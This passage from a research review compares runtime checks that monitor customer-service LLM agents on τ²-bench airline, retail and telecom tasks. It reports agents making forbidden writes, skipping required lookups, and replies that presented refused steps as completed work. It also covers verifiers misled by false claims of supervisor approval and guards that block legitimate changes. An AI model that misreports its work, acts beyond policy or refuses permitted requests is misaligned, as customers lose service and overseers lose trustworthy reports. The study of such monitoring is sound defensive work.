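With GPT-4.1 as the agent and four runs of each airline task, about half of the writes were invalid without the checker and 29% were invalid with it. With the checker, the agent also made fewer correct writes, and its average success rose only slightly. The checker mainly made the agent more consistent. Requiring success in all four runs instead of one lowered the success rate by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

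### Rules over the history of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records each message, tool call and result, and links each one to earlier events that may have influenced it. The policy rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Before a call runs, FORGE applies these rules to the record to determine whether to deny it.

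One airline rule blocks a booking that includes bags if the customer never asked for any, and another uses the customer's stated reason for cancelling. In retail, a rule can trace an order through several calls to find the original payment method. A gate that sees only the current database could check the payment method if the order record contains it, but could not tell whether the customer had asked for bags.

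Palumbo and colleagues tested three recent models on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with four runs each.

| Domain | Agent | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four runs succeed, without | All four runs succeed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
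| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

On average, FORGE removed 27% of airline failures and about 8% of retail failures. The airline result for GPT-5.2 makes the unrepeated finding of Reddy and colleagues more credible. In both studies the model succeeded in just over 60% of ungated runs and gained at least ten percentage points, even though the rules and the simulated customers differed. Gemini succeeded in only three fewer airline runs out of 200, but the number of tasks it completed in all four runs fell from 38 to 34.

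Palumbo and colleagues also split their results by whether FORGE had blocked anything. It had in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and average success on those rose by 31.1 points. This accounts for the entire airline gain, since 33 × 31.1/150 = 6.8 points. In retail, success rose by 8.3 points on the 72 combinations with a block and must have fallen slightly on the rest.

The checks cost little. A decision typically took less than a millisecond, and the typical run time rose by less than 7%.

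### LeanGuard and the cost of blocking

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A rule can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has already read a particular order. They proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. LeanGuard blocks the call if data is missing or malformed, whereas the fail-open gates of Reddy and colleagues would allow it.

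The test of LeanGuard used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on all three τ²-bench domains. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). When the agent also received the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from 72.7% (p = 0.21).

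The guard had little room to reduce failures. About 380 of the unguarded runs failed, and only 28 runs are known to have contained a forbidden change. Even if all 28 had failed and the guard had fixed every one, it would have removed about 7% of the failures.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across its two versions, so it had more chances to block a call wrongly. Many of the calls could not have done any damage, including 551 invalid ones, nearly all from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone with tools they did not have. But 164 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. Another 338 were writes blocked because the customer had not confirmed them, as judged by a separate model call. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment was sometimes wrong, so some of the blocks were probably mistaken.

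Comparing LeanGuard with and without explanations for its blocks helps separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block itself. With the explanation, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) without it. Success was two percentage points higher with the explanation, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.13). In both versions, most denied actions never went ahead, which is the right outcome when the policy forbids them outright.

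Sankar and colleagues also tried to repair calls without the model. For 252 calls denied because of a wrong argument, they used Lean to search for a small edit that it could prove acceptable. It found one for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of those, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search only on recorded calls, not during live agent runs.

### Showing a rule compared with enforcing it

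An agent may not need its wrong steps blocked if it has the right information. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this on simulated procurement projects, where a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and orders others again. The agent had to do each eligible step exactly once. It worked from the conversation alone or with one of three additions: an accurate checklist, an instruction each turn about whether to act, or that instruction plus a gate that blocked wrong steps.

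| Qwen3-235B, projects with ten steps | Conversation only | Checklist | Instruction | Instruction and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning before each turn | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| With reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

The gate's advantage was much smaller when the model reasoned first, because it then made fewer errors for the gate to stop.

On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a gate built from the policy raised the same model's success from 39% to 54%, a net removal of 25% of failures. The interval for the gain was 4 to 26 points. The agent succeeded on 52% of tasks when it was shown the information without any blocking, and on 49% when it received a warning it could override. Most of the gain may therefore come from the information. Reminders hardly helped in ToolGuard's results, but they repeated general policy text and left the agent to apply it. Information about the current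 case may be more useful.

The gate blocked every write that broke an encoded rule, but the share of runs with a wrongful write fell only from 54% to 35%. The remaining wrongful writes broke none of the encoded rules. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, rarely attempted writes that the gate could catch, and its success did not change.

These airline and retail results are not directly comparable, because the agents, rules and versions of the tasks differ.

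| Study | Tasks | Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks | Net removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, 50 | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | 18% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, 50 | gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 27% |
| Zhang, Kweon and Han | Airline | Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% | 25% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Airline, 50 | Three models | 74.7% | 81.5% | 27% |
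| Palumbo and colleagues | Retail, 114 | Three models | 86.3% | 87.4% | 8% |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | Airline, 22 selected | One agent | 45.0% | 68.5% | 43% |
| Sankar and colleagues, with hints | All three domains, 278 | Five models | 72.7% | 70.9% | −7% |

The share of failures that checks remove seems to depend less on the language the rules are written in than on which failures there are to fix. Four hand-written Python gates and a full Datalog policy removed the same share of airline failures by GPT-5.2-era models, within the wide margins of error. The two weakest results come from retail and from agents that seldom made a forbidden change.

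### Rules that block their own preconditions

A badly compiled rule can make a task impossible. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn this sentence into a rule, the rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent can only authenticate a customer with one of two tools, which look the customer up by email or by name and postcode, and the rule blocked those too. The agent would have been unable to use any tool in any retail conversation.

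Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that checks rules for such faults before they go into use. Each rule names a condition and the tools the rule applies to. For each condition, a table lists the tools that can satisfy it and the arguments it reads. The compiler can then find the authentication fault by checking whether a rule blocks any tool that can satisfy its condition. If so, the compiler exempts that tool from the rule. These checks don't use a language model.

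They asked the model to extract the rules five times and counted the defects among all the candidates.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
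| Defective candidates | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

After repairs, a majority vote and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues skipped verification in an ablation on the same candidates, most of the rules put into use in each domain could not work. A larger model also produced an unworkable airline rule, which required authentication even though the airline has no authentication tool and would have blocked every call to all 14 tools.

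Other faults involve the meaning of a rule, so comparing names doesn't reveal them. The telecom policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replayed them over recorded conversations in which an agent without gates had succeeded. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The method requires successful recordings and can miss a faulty rule that rarely applies.

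The finished rules prevented most of the violations they were written to catch. With a 26-billion-parameter agent, the share of airline writes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116), while the number of compliant writes hardly changed, from 119 to 113. In retail, violations fell from 188 to 40 and compliant writes rose from 423 to 542, perhaps because agents asked for confirmation after a block and tried again. Much of the airline baseline comes from a strict reading that requires a separate confirmation for each write. If one confirmation can cover several writes, the baseline is 36.8%.

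Airline success improved significantly when Yu and colleagues counted only tasks that succeeded in two, three or four runs, but the average single-run success rate did not. Eliminating almost every measured violation therefore did not clearly raise the single-run rate.

Even a correct rule fails if the data behind it are wrong. In the procurement projects, Zhang, Kweon and Han deliberately corrupted the gate's record of which steps were finished and which depended on others. With about one error per project, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%, and with about two it fell to 41%. A single unfinished step marked as done was enough to make a project fail, because the gate then blocked the agent from doing that step.

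The gate in those projects also caused silent failures. It reported a refusal only on the next turn, after the agent had replied to the user. For Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused steps looked like completed work in that reply. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, none of the 89 refused steps looked completed, and the success rate stayed the same.

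## How much more do checks that read the conversation remove?

With a verifier that reads the conversation, three agents passed every τ²-bench airline task that calls for a refusal, in all four trials. The verifier barely changed their results on tasks that require the agent to act. When a task counted as passed only if all four trials succeeded, the verifier removed 22% of airline failures, about the same share as rules in code have removed. It removed almost none of the failures in retail and telecom. A later system that tells the agent its next step after each customer message did better on tasks that require action. It removed most of the telecom failures, though from a very weak baseline.

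### Rules about what the customer said

A check that reads only the tool call and the database can't determine whether the customer agreed to a change.

Of the 29 airline requirements that Kang and colleagues classified as depending on the dialogue or an earlier lookup, 15 depend on the dialogue alone, 10 on a lookup alone and 4 on both. A gate with database access can do the lookups itself, so a check needs the conversation for 19 of the policy's 43 requirements, or 44%.

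Kang and colleagues also prove how much accuracy a guard loses if it sees only the call. Let A be the call, H the conversation and tool results before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. The guard predicts a probability of compliance. Its error is the squared difference between that prediction and the truth, which is 1 for a compliant call and 0 for any other. Even a guard that sees the full history has an expected error of at least

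E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))],

because some cases remain uncertain. A guard that sees only the call has an extra expected error of at least

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

This is the variance of the compliance probability across the histories that lead to the same call. If the customer confirmed in one history and not in the other, and the two are equally likely, then p is 1 or 0 with a mean of 0.5, and the extra error is

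0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

Such a guard can do no better than predict 0.5 every time. If it has to allow or reject the call, it is wrong half the time. If customers had confirmed in nine out of ten histories, the extra error would be only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a guard that allowed every call would be wrong one time in ten. Reading the conversation is therefore most valuable when agents often skip the confirmation.

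The result concerns the information a guard receives, not whether the guard is code or a language model. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes Python checks for τ²-bench that take the conversation as input. But code has trouble interpreting free text. Kang and colleagues point out that FORGE's published airline rules search messages for listed keywords, so the rules can fail when a customer phrases a request differently. A language model handles paraphrase better, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will judge the conversation correctly.

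### PolicyGuard on the airline tasks

PolicyGuard's verifier may accept a fact only if a tool result confirms it, whatever the customer claims. It receives a checklist along with the policy as a guide, but an unmet item does not force a block. In the main test, the verifier always used the same model as the agent, so a weak agent could not benefit from a stronger model's judgment.

Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's design allows its generated functions to read the conversation, but Kang and colleagues report that the public code they tested does not give the functions this access. The table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks on which each agent succeeded in all four trials (pass^4).

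| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

To show where the gains come from, the table separates the 24 tasks that call for a refusal from the 26 that call for a change. The entries are numbers of tasks.

| Agent | Refusal, no guard | Refusal, ToolGuard | Refusal, PolicyGuard | Action, no guard | Action, ToolGuard | Action, PolicyGuard |
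|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With PolicyGuard, every agent passed all 24 refusal tasks, so all 52 remaining failures were on tasks that required a change. Without a guard, those tasks accounted for 54 of the 67 failures. A perfect refusal check could therefore remove at most 13 of the 67, or 19%.

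The improvement is smaller when each run is counted separately. The three agents failed 169 of 600 runs without a guard and 150 with PolicyGuard, or 11% fewer. In the studies described earlier, gates that read stored data removed 18% to 27% of failed airline runs, though with different agents. On the stricter four-trial measure, PolicyGuard removed 22% of failures, the same share as FORGE removed across its three models.

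PolicyGuard made Gemini more consistent but not more successful on average. The agent succeeded in 140 of 200 runs without the verifier and 139 with it. With the verifier, all 96 refusal runs passed, so the other 43 successes were on action tasks, where the customer was entitled to a change. Without it, six refusal tasks each had at least one failed trial, so at most 90 refusal runs passed and at least 50 action runs did. Gemini therefore succeeded in at least seven fewer action runs with the verifier.

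### Block rates and statistical caveats

ToolGuard did worse than no guard at all with two of the three agents, because it blocked many legitimate changes. With ToolGuard on, only about 60 database changes ran in each agent's 200 runs, although 104 of those runs needed at least one. More than 40 runs per agent must therefore have failed because they ended without a needed change. ToolGuard's developers had tested it only on tasks where the customer asks for something forbidden.

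PolicyGuard blocked fewer of the attempted changes and caught more of those on refusal tasks.

| Agent | ToolGuard, share blocked | PolicyGuard, share blocked | ToolGuard, caught on refusal tasks | PolicyGuard, caught on refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 44% | 12 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 37% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 58% | 5 of 16 | 18 of 19 |

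Most of PolicyGuard's blocks were still on tasks that required a change, though not all of those were mistakes.

The statistical evidence that PolicyGuard helps is strong for refusal tasks but weak for action tasks. Across the three agents, it fixed 13 failures on refusal tasks and caused none. On action tasks it fixed seven and caused five, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% interval for the overall gain is 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. Because Claude's gain was so small, Kang and colleagues ran four more trials with and without the verifier, and then found a gain of 4 points in average success (interval 0.5 to 7.5).

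### Removing the dialogue, the policy and the independent verifier

Kang and colleagues tested variants of the verifier with GPT 5.4. One variant had the policy but no checklist. With it, the agent failed every run on the action tasks when the dialogue was hidden from the verifier, and succeeded in 26% when the dialogue was restored. They attribute the 26-point difference to the dialogue. But *POLICYGUIDE*, a later paper by the same team (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), reports that the agent succeeded in 43% of runs on these tasks with no verifier. Reading the conversation made this verifier less harmful on action tasks, but the agent still did better without it.

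With the checklist added to the policy, the agent's success rate recovered to 44% of action runs, about the same as without a guard. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text and kept the checklist, success fell to 29% and the block rate rose from 44% to 60%. But they also changed the verdict rule so that any unmet checklist item forced a block, so the test can't separate the effect of removing the policy text from the effect of the stricter rule.

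When the agent instead rechecked each proposed change itself, using the same policy and checklist, it passed 25 of the 50 tasks in all four trials, compared with 23 without a guard and 29 with the separate verifier. Rechecking alone may therefore explain a third of the verifier's gain, but differences of two and four tasks are too small to be sure.

A cheaper verifier kept part of the benefit. With GPT 5.4-mini checking GPT 5.4, pass^4 was 52%, the same as with ToolGuard, and the median delay for a call that passed fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds. When GPT 5.4-mini was both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 20% to 36%. The weaker agent attempted more forbidden calls, so the verifier had more to catch.

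An independent test found no advantage for a verifier that reads the conversation over checks written in code. Yu and colleagues built their own version of a PolicyGuard-style verifier and compared it with their compiled gate, whose rules include customer confirmation. Average airline success differed by 0.4 points, with an interval of about ±5 points. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 runs and increased the average run time from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the gate took about three microseconds per decision.

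### What the verifier gets wrong

PolicyGuard let two calls through on refusal tasks, both of them invalid. In one, the verifier accepted Claude's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it accepted Gemini's claim that a flight operated on the requested date. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so the database stayed correct and the runs passed. The verifier's instructions warn against unsupported claims by customers, but here it accepted unsupported claims by the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a similar weakness in models that judge finished τ²-bench runs, which tend to treat an agent's confident statements as evidence that it completed the task.

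In the false blocks that Kang and colleagues examined, the verifier applied the rules too literally. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The verifier rejected the change because this was not the single word "yes". Gemini succeeded in all four trials of this task without a guard, but in only one with the verifier. In another task, the verifier required a formal insurance offer with prices and benefits after the customer had already declined insurance, and successes fell from four to two.

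Many blocks do no harm if the agent recovers. On one task, the verifier blocked nine calls, some for overly strict reasons, but the agent still succeeded in all four trials, compared with three without a guard.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether false approvals could mislead the verifier. In two versions of the test, the simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had approved the request or that the agent had already done the required checks. In a third, a tool's output contained the claim of approval. GPT 5.4 passed 21 to 23 of the 24 refusal tasks with PolicyGuard and 16 to 18 without it. Users who keep changing tactics are harder to resist. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two runtime defences reduced failures against such users by only 8% to 9% on average.

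### Retail and telecom

PolicyGuard hardly helped outside the airline domain. With GPT 5.4, the number of retail tasks that passed all four trials rose from 68 to 69 out of 114, and in telecom it rose from 22 to 23. Without the checklist, the verifier reduced these numbers to 62 and 17.

The retail tools already enforce many of the rules. In telecom, much of the work happens on the customer's phone, and PolicyGuard can't flag a skipped diagnosis if the agent doesn't then propose a change to stored data.

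### LedgerAgent's record of known facts

An agent can also break a rule because it loses track of something it has already read. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a ledger, a structured record of what the tools have returned. Software files each customer, order or reservation under a fixed name and shows the whole ledger to the model before every turn. Only successful lookups update the ledger, so after a change, the agent has to look up the data again before the ledger shows the new state.

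A gate then compares each proposed change with the ledger, using 10 rules for airline tasks, 12 for retail and 6 for telecom. It can allow the call, refuse it, or return it with a reason so the agent can revise it. None of this needs an extra model call. LedgerAgent doesn't interpret what the customer said, so it mainly covers rules that depend on earlier lookups.

In one retail task, a customer returned a tablet and wanted the $989.70 back on his Mastercard. The card was in his profile, but he had paid for the order with a gift card, and the policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The ledger contained the order's payment history, and the gate returned the call with the reason the Mastercard wasn't allowed. The customer accepted the gift card, and the corrected refund went through.

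Uddin and colleagues tested three open models in the τ²-bench domains and in telehealth, a set of 20 medical-service tasks for which they wrote no gate rules. The table gives average success before and after they added LedgerAgent.

| Domain | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 | Net removal of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 69.0% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 63.0% | 16% |
| Retail | 57.5% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 33.6% → 58.1% | 30% |
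| Telecom | 90.8% → 76.5% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 81.8% → 74.8% | −55% |
| Telehealth | 15.0% → 25.0% | 20.0% → 27.5% | 18.8% → 28.8% | 11% |

The paper emphasises averages across domains, which hide a fall in telecom success for all three models. One possible cause is that telecom customers can also change the data, so the ledger may be out of date. Uddin and colleagues report large gains on telecom tasks that require the agent to change data, but these make up 94 of the 114 tasks, so the gains are hard to reconcile with the overall fall unless success on the other 20 fell sharply.

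They attribute the improvement elsewhere to both the ledger and the gate, but don't publish results for each one alone in the domains that have gates. Telehealth comes closest to such a test because it had no gate rules. Success there rose by 7.5 to 10 points, so the ledger probably helps by itself, although 20 tasks is a small sample. The retail result also supports this. Gates have added little in retail in other studies, so the 30% reduction is more likely to come from showing the model the facts. The models were also weak to begin with, which left more failures to fix.

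In 70% of the remaining failures, the agent never took a required action, and in 20% it used wrong arguments, according to an automatic classification. In retail, agents often agreed to change several items, ran into a payment restriction and transferred the customer to a human, although the policy allowed another way to complete the request.

### PolicyGuide's advice after each message

PolicyGuide tries to prevent omissions by telling the agent what to do before it acts. A language model first turns the written policy into a map of the permitted steps and their order, with 104 to 158 steps per domain. After each customer message, a verifier works out where every open request stands on this map. It stops at the first requirement the agent has not met and tells the agent to do that next. Software stores the position, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it each time.

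Under the telecom policy, an agent collecting an overdue bill must check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment and then check that the bill is paid. A verifier that runs before the payment call can't check that last step. Kang and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 telecom requirements depend on order in this way, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail.

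A proof shows that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a correct procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first wrong step. PolicyGuide doesn't fully meet this condition because its verifier normally runs only once between two customer messages, and the agent may take several actions in that time.

The main test used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, with four trials per task.

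| Domain | Average success: no guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | All four trials succeed: no guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 40.6% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide removed 38% of failed runs in airline, about 4% in retail and 78% in telecom. Its advantage over PolicyGuard on the four-trial measure is clear only in telecom, where the interval is 30 to 53 points. The airline interval is −8 to 16 points, which includes zero.

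The telecom gain started from a weak baseline. Kimi K2.5 reached 90.8% with no guard in the LedgerAgent test, and the public leaderboard runs described earlier averaged 89%. The simulated customers and settings differed, but PolicyGuide seems to have raised GPT 5.4 to roughly the level that other agents reach without help. A stronger telecom agent would have far fewer failures for PolicyGuide to remove.

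Kang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the share of tasks that passed all four trials. The retail and telecom tests used smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent has the map but no external verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| External verifier has the policy text but no map | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
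| Full PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The map helped little when the agent had to follow it alone, and it made results considerably worse in retail. An external verifier without the map helped somewhat in two domains. Most of the gain appeared only when the verifier tracked the agent's position on the map and gave the agent the next step.

The guidance also introduced errors. The agent failed 18 of 160 telecom runs with PolicyGuide on. In 10 of these, the verifier told it to transfer the customer to a human even though the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was necessary but never made it. PolicyGuide also added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each conversation, and conversations took five to six times as long.

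### Blocking a call or advising the next step

PolicyGuard removed a net 15 failures, 13 of them on the benchmark's refusal tasks, where blocking is enough. Its messages about missing steps may have helped agents recover from blocks, but they produced no clear gain on tasks that required a change.

PolicyGuide relies much less on blocking. It intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, and the agent can then repeat the call. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 recorded situations, every call went through. Yet PolicyGuide is the system that improved results on tasks that require a change. Of the 26 such airline tasks, the number that passed all four trials rose from 5 to 9 with GPT 5.4 and from 6 to 12 with Gemini. Claude passed 15 with either system.

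This suggests that advice accounts for most of PolicyGuide's gain, particularly in telecom, where many required steps involve no call that a gate could block. The result agrees with Zhang, Kweon and Han's test, in which showing the agent the relevant facts produced most of a gate's benefit. Confirming this directly would require running PolicyGuide with its advice but no interception, and PolicyGuard with a bare rejection instead of its explanation. The published ablations include neither test, and the version that gives the agent the map removes both the advice and the interception.

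Weaker blocking made refusals slightly less reliable. With PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 and Gemini each passed 22 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four trials, compared with all 24 under PolicyGuard. An operator could use PolicyGuide's advice and still have PolicyGuard check every change, which might preserve both gains, but Kang and colleagues did not test the two together.

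## Which multi-step policy breaches escape both the checks and the score?

Final-state scoring misses a policy breach whenever the forbidden route and the permitted one leave the same data. An agent can update records in the wrong order, skip a confirmation or change a booking without reading the records it should have checked, and still get full marks. Across six models on airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent called a tool to change data were scored as successful despite including such an unchecked change. Gates that only block forbidden changes let these calls through, because the changes themselves are allowed. With one guard, the share of changes that followed a skipped read rose, largely because the guard blocked many other changes.

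### Rules that leave no trace in the data

In τ²-bench's shop, the rules forbid further changes to a pending order once its items have been changed, so an agent that also has to correct the delivery address must do that first. The address tool doesn't enforce this rule, because it accepts orders with the status "pending (item modified)". The two changes affect different fields, so an agent that changes the items and then the address leaves the same database as one that followed the rule.

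Palumbo and colleagues looked for such breaches in their 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, their system for blocking forbidden calls. Some retail tasks have written assertions as well as a database check, but none of the assertions covers the order of authentication, the validity of a confirmation or the lock after a modification.

| Breach | Runs | Runs with full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up products before authenticating the customer | 17 | 13 |
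| Changing the address after the items, in a later turn | 3 | 3 |
| Changing the address after the items, in the same batch of calls | 8 | 6 |

They also found two runs with full reward in which the agent changed an address before the customer had confirmed.

These breaches are rare. If no run was counted twice, 24 runs earned full reward despite such a breach, about 2% of the successful runs. Most did little harm because the early lookups concerned the shop's products, not anyone's account. But the audit systematically covered only two rules. A reversed change could also matter more in a real shop, for example if changing the items released the order to the warehouse.

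Agents far more often break another rule, found in both policies, that allows only one tool call at a time. Neither the score nor FORGE's rules enforce it. Among airline turns with a tool call, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% without FORGE and 34.0% with it. In retail, the share was about 20% either way. Much of this is probably harmless, as when an agent looks up three reservations together. A batch is risky when it contains both a lookup and a change that depends on the result, because the agent writes both calls before it sees any result. The log may still list the lookup first, which makes it look as if the agent used the result to decide on the change.

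A gate can also miss breaches of a rule that it encodes. FORGE's airline rules block changes to a reservation until the customer has confirmed, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even one for a different reservation. If a customer agrees to cancel one booking and the agent then cancels a second without asking, the rules allow the second cancellation. The run still gets full reward if the reference solution cancels both. FORGE's stricter retail rules tie a carried-over confirmation to the particular order.

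### Detecting a change made without evidence

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents skip a required read and still reach the right result. Several of them also developed ToolGuard, the system of generated Python checks.

They give the example of a patient who asks a clinic's agent for an appointment, gives her customer number and says she is a Gold member, which affects the price. They report that virtually all agents then calculate the payment without looking up her membership. The price is still correct if she is telling the truth, but otherwise the clinic loses money.

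The definition of a near-miss uses ToolGuard's functions to determine which reads a change requires. For a mutating call m, let G(m) be the set of lookups that the functions make in order to check it. For each lookup r in G(m), let E(r) be the set of read-only calls that would provide the same information, including r itself. The call is adequately informed if

for every r in G(m), some call in E(r) occurs before m in the run.

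If this condition fails but the run still ends in the reference state, the call is a near-miss. If the agent skips a read and makes a forbidden change, the final data will normally differ from the reference, so the ordinary score catches the error.

The detector works through a finished run as follows:

1. It finds each mutating call and runs the matching guard function with the same arguments.
2. When the function looks up a record, the detector searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
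3. If it finds neither, it reports a near-miss.

Looking for equivalent tool calls prevents many false reports. For example, the airline's policy requires a newly booked flight to have the status "available". An agent can check this with get_flight_status or by searching for direct flights between the two cities, which lists the available ones.

Rabinovich and colleagues tried two ways to do this search. In one, a language model reads the history each time. In the other, it writes search code in advance, and the detector reuses that code for every run. To compare them, one of the researchers hand-labelled about 400 runs, 200 each from Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5. Near-misses occurred in 7% of each agent's runs, or about 28 in total. The table compares the detector's reports with these labels.

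| Search method | Precision, Claude runs | Recall, Claude runs | Precision, Kimi runs | Recall, Kimi runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Direct search by Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Direct search by GPT-5.1-Codex | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of method greatly affects the measured near-miss rates. GPT-5.1-Codex's code often failed to find reads that were in the run, and would have put the rates at 17% and 20% instead of 7%. Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude's code for their main results. Its perfect score may overstate its accuracy, because they chose it using the same labelled runs and one person's labels were the only standard. With 28 near-misses, its true recall could also be as low as 88% despite the perfect score.

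### Near-miss rates in six models

Each of the six agents attempted 50 corrected airline tasks four times. The last column of the table is the number of near-misses divided by the number of runs that reached the reference state.

| Agent | Runs with a mutating call | Near-misses | Share of those runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% | 10% |
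| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 8.4% | 15% |

The published range of 8% to 17% is a share of the runs in which the agent made at least one mutating call. As a share of all 200 runs per agent, the range is 4% to 8.5%. Rabinovich and colleagues also describe the 8% to 17% as a share of successful runs, but the denominator must include failed runs, because Qwen made mutating calls in 144 runs and succeeded in only about 78. Qwen's near-miss rate looks low because many of its runs with mutating calls failed for other reasons.

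The share of successful runs that were near misses is more useful for judging the score. Across the six agents, about 11% of successful runs depended on a customer's claim or an assumption that happened to be right. A model's rate of outright policy violations did not predict its near-miss rate.

Most near-misses occurred when agents changed flights. The lookup they skipped most often was get_flight_status, which would have shown whether the new flight was available. Agents also relied on the payment method recorded in the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's profile. Rabinovich and colleagues added get_flight_status and one other lookup to the standard benchmark so that agents could check everything the policy requires, and the rates might differ without these additions.

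The detector could understate the rates for several reasons. It checks only for missing reads, so it doesn't catch missing confirmations or violations of any rule that ToolGuard's generated functions leave out. An agent also gets credit for a lookup even if it ignored the result. The search instructions allow a partial match, so an agent that had seen part of a flight's record, but not its status, might pass.

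It is less clear how much harm near-misses predict, because Rabinovich and colleagues didn't rerun the same tasks with false claims in place of the customers' true ones. An agent that trusts a plausible customer might still look up the booking of a suspicious one.

### Near-misses with a guard switched on

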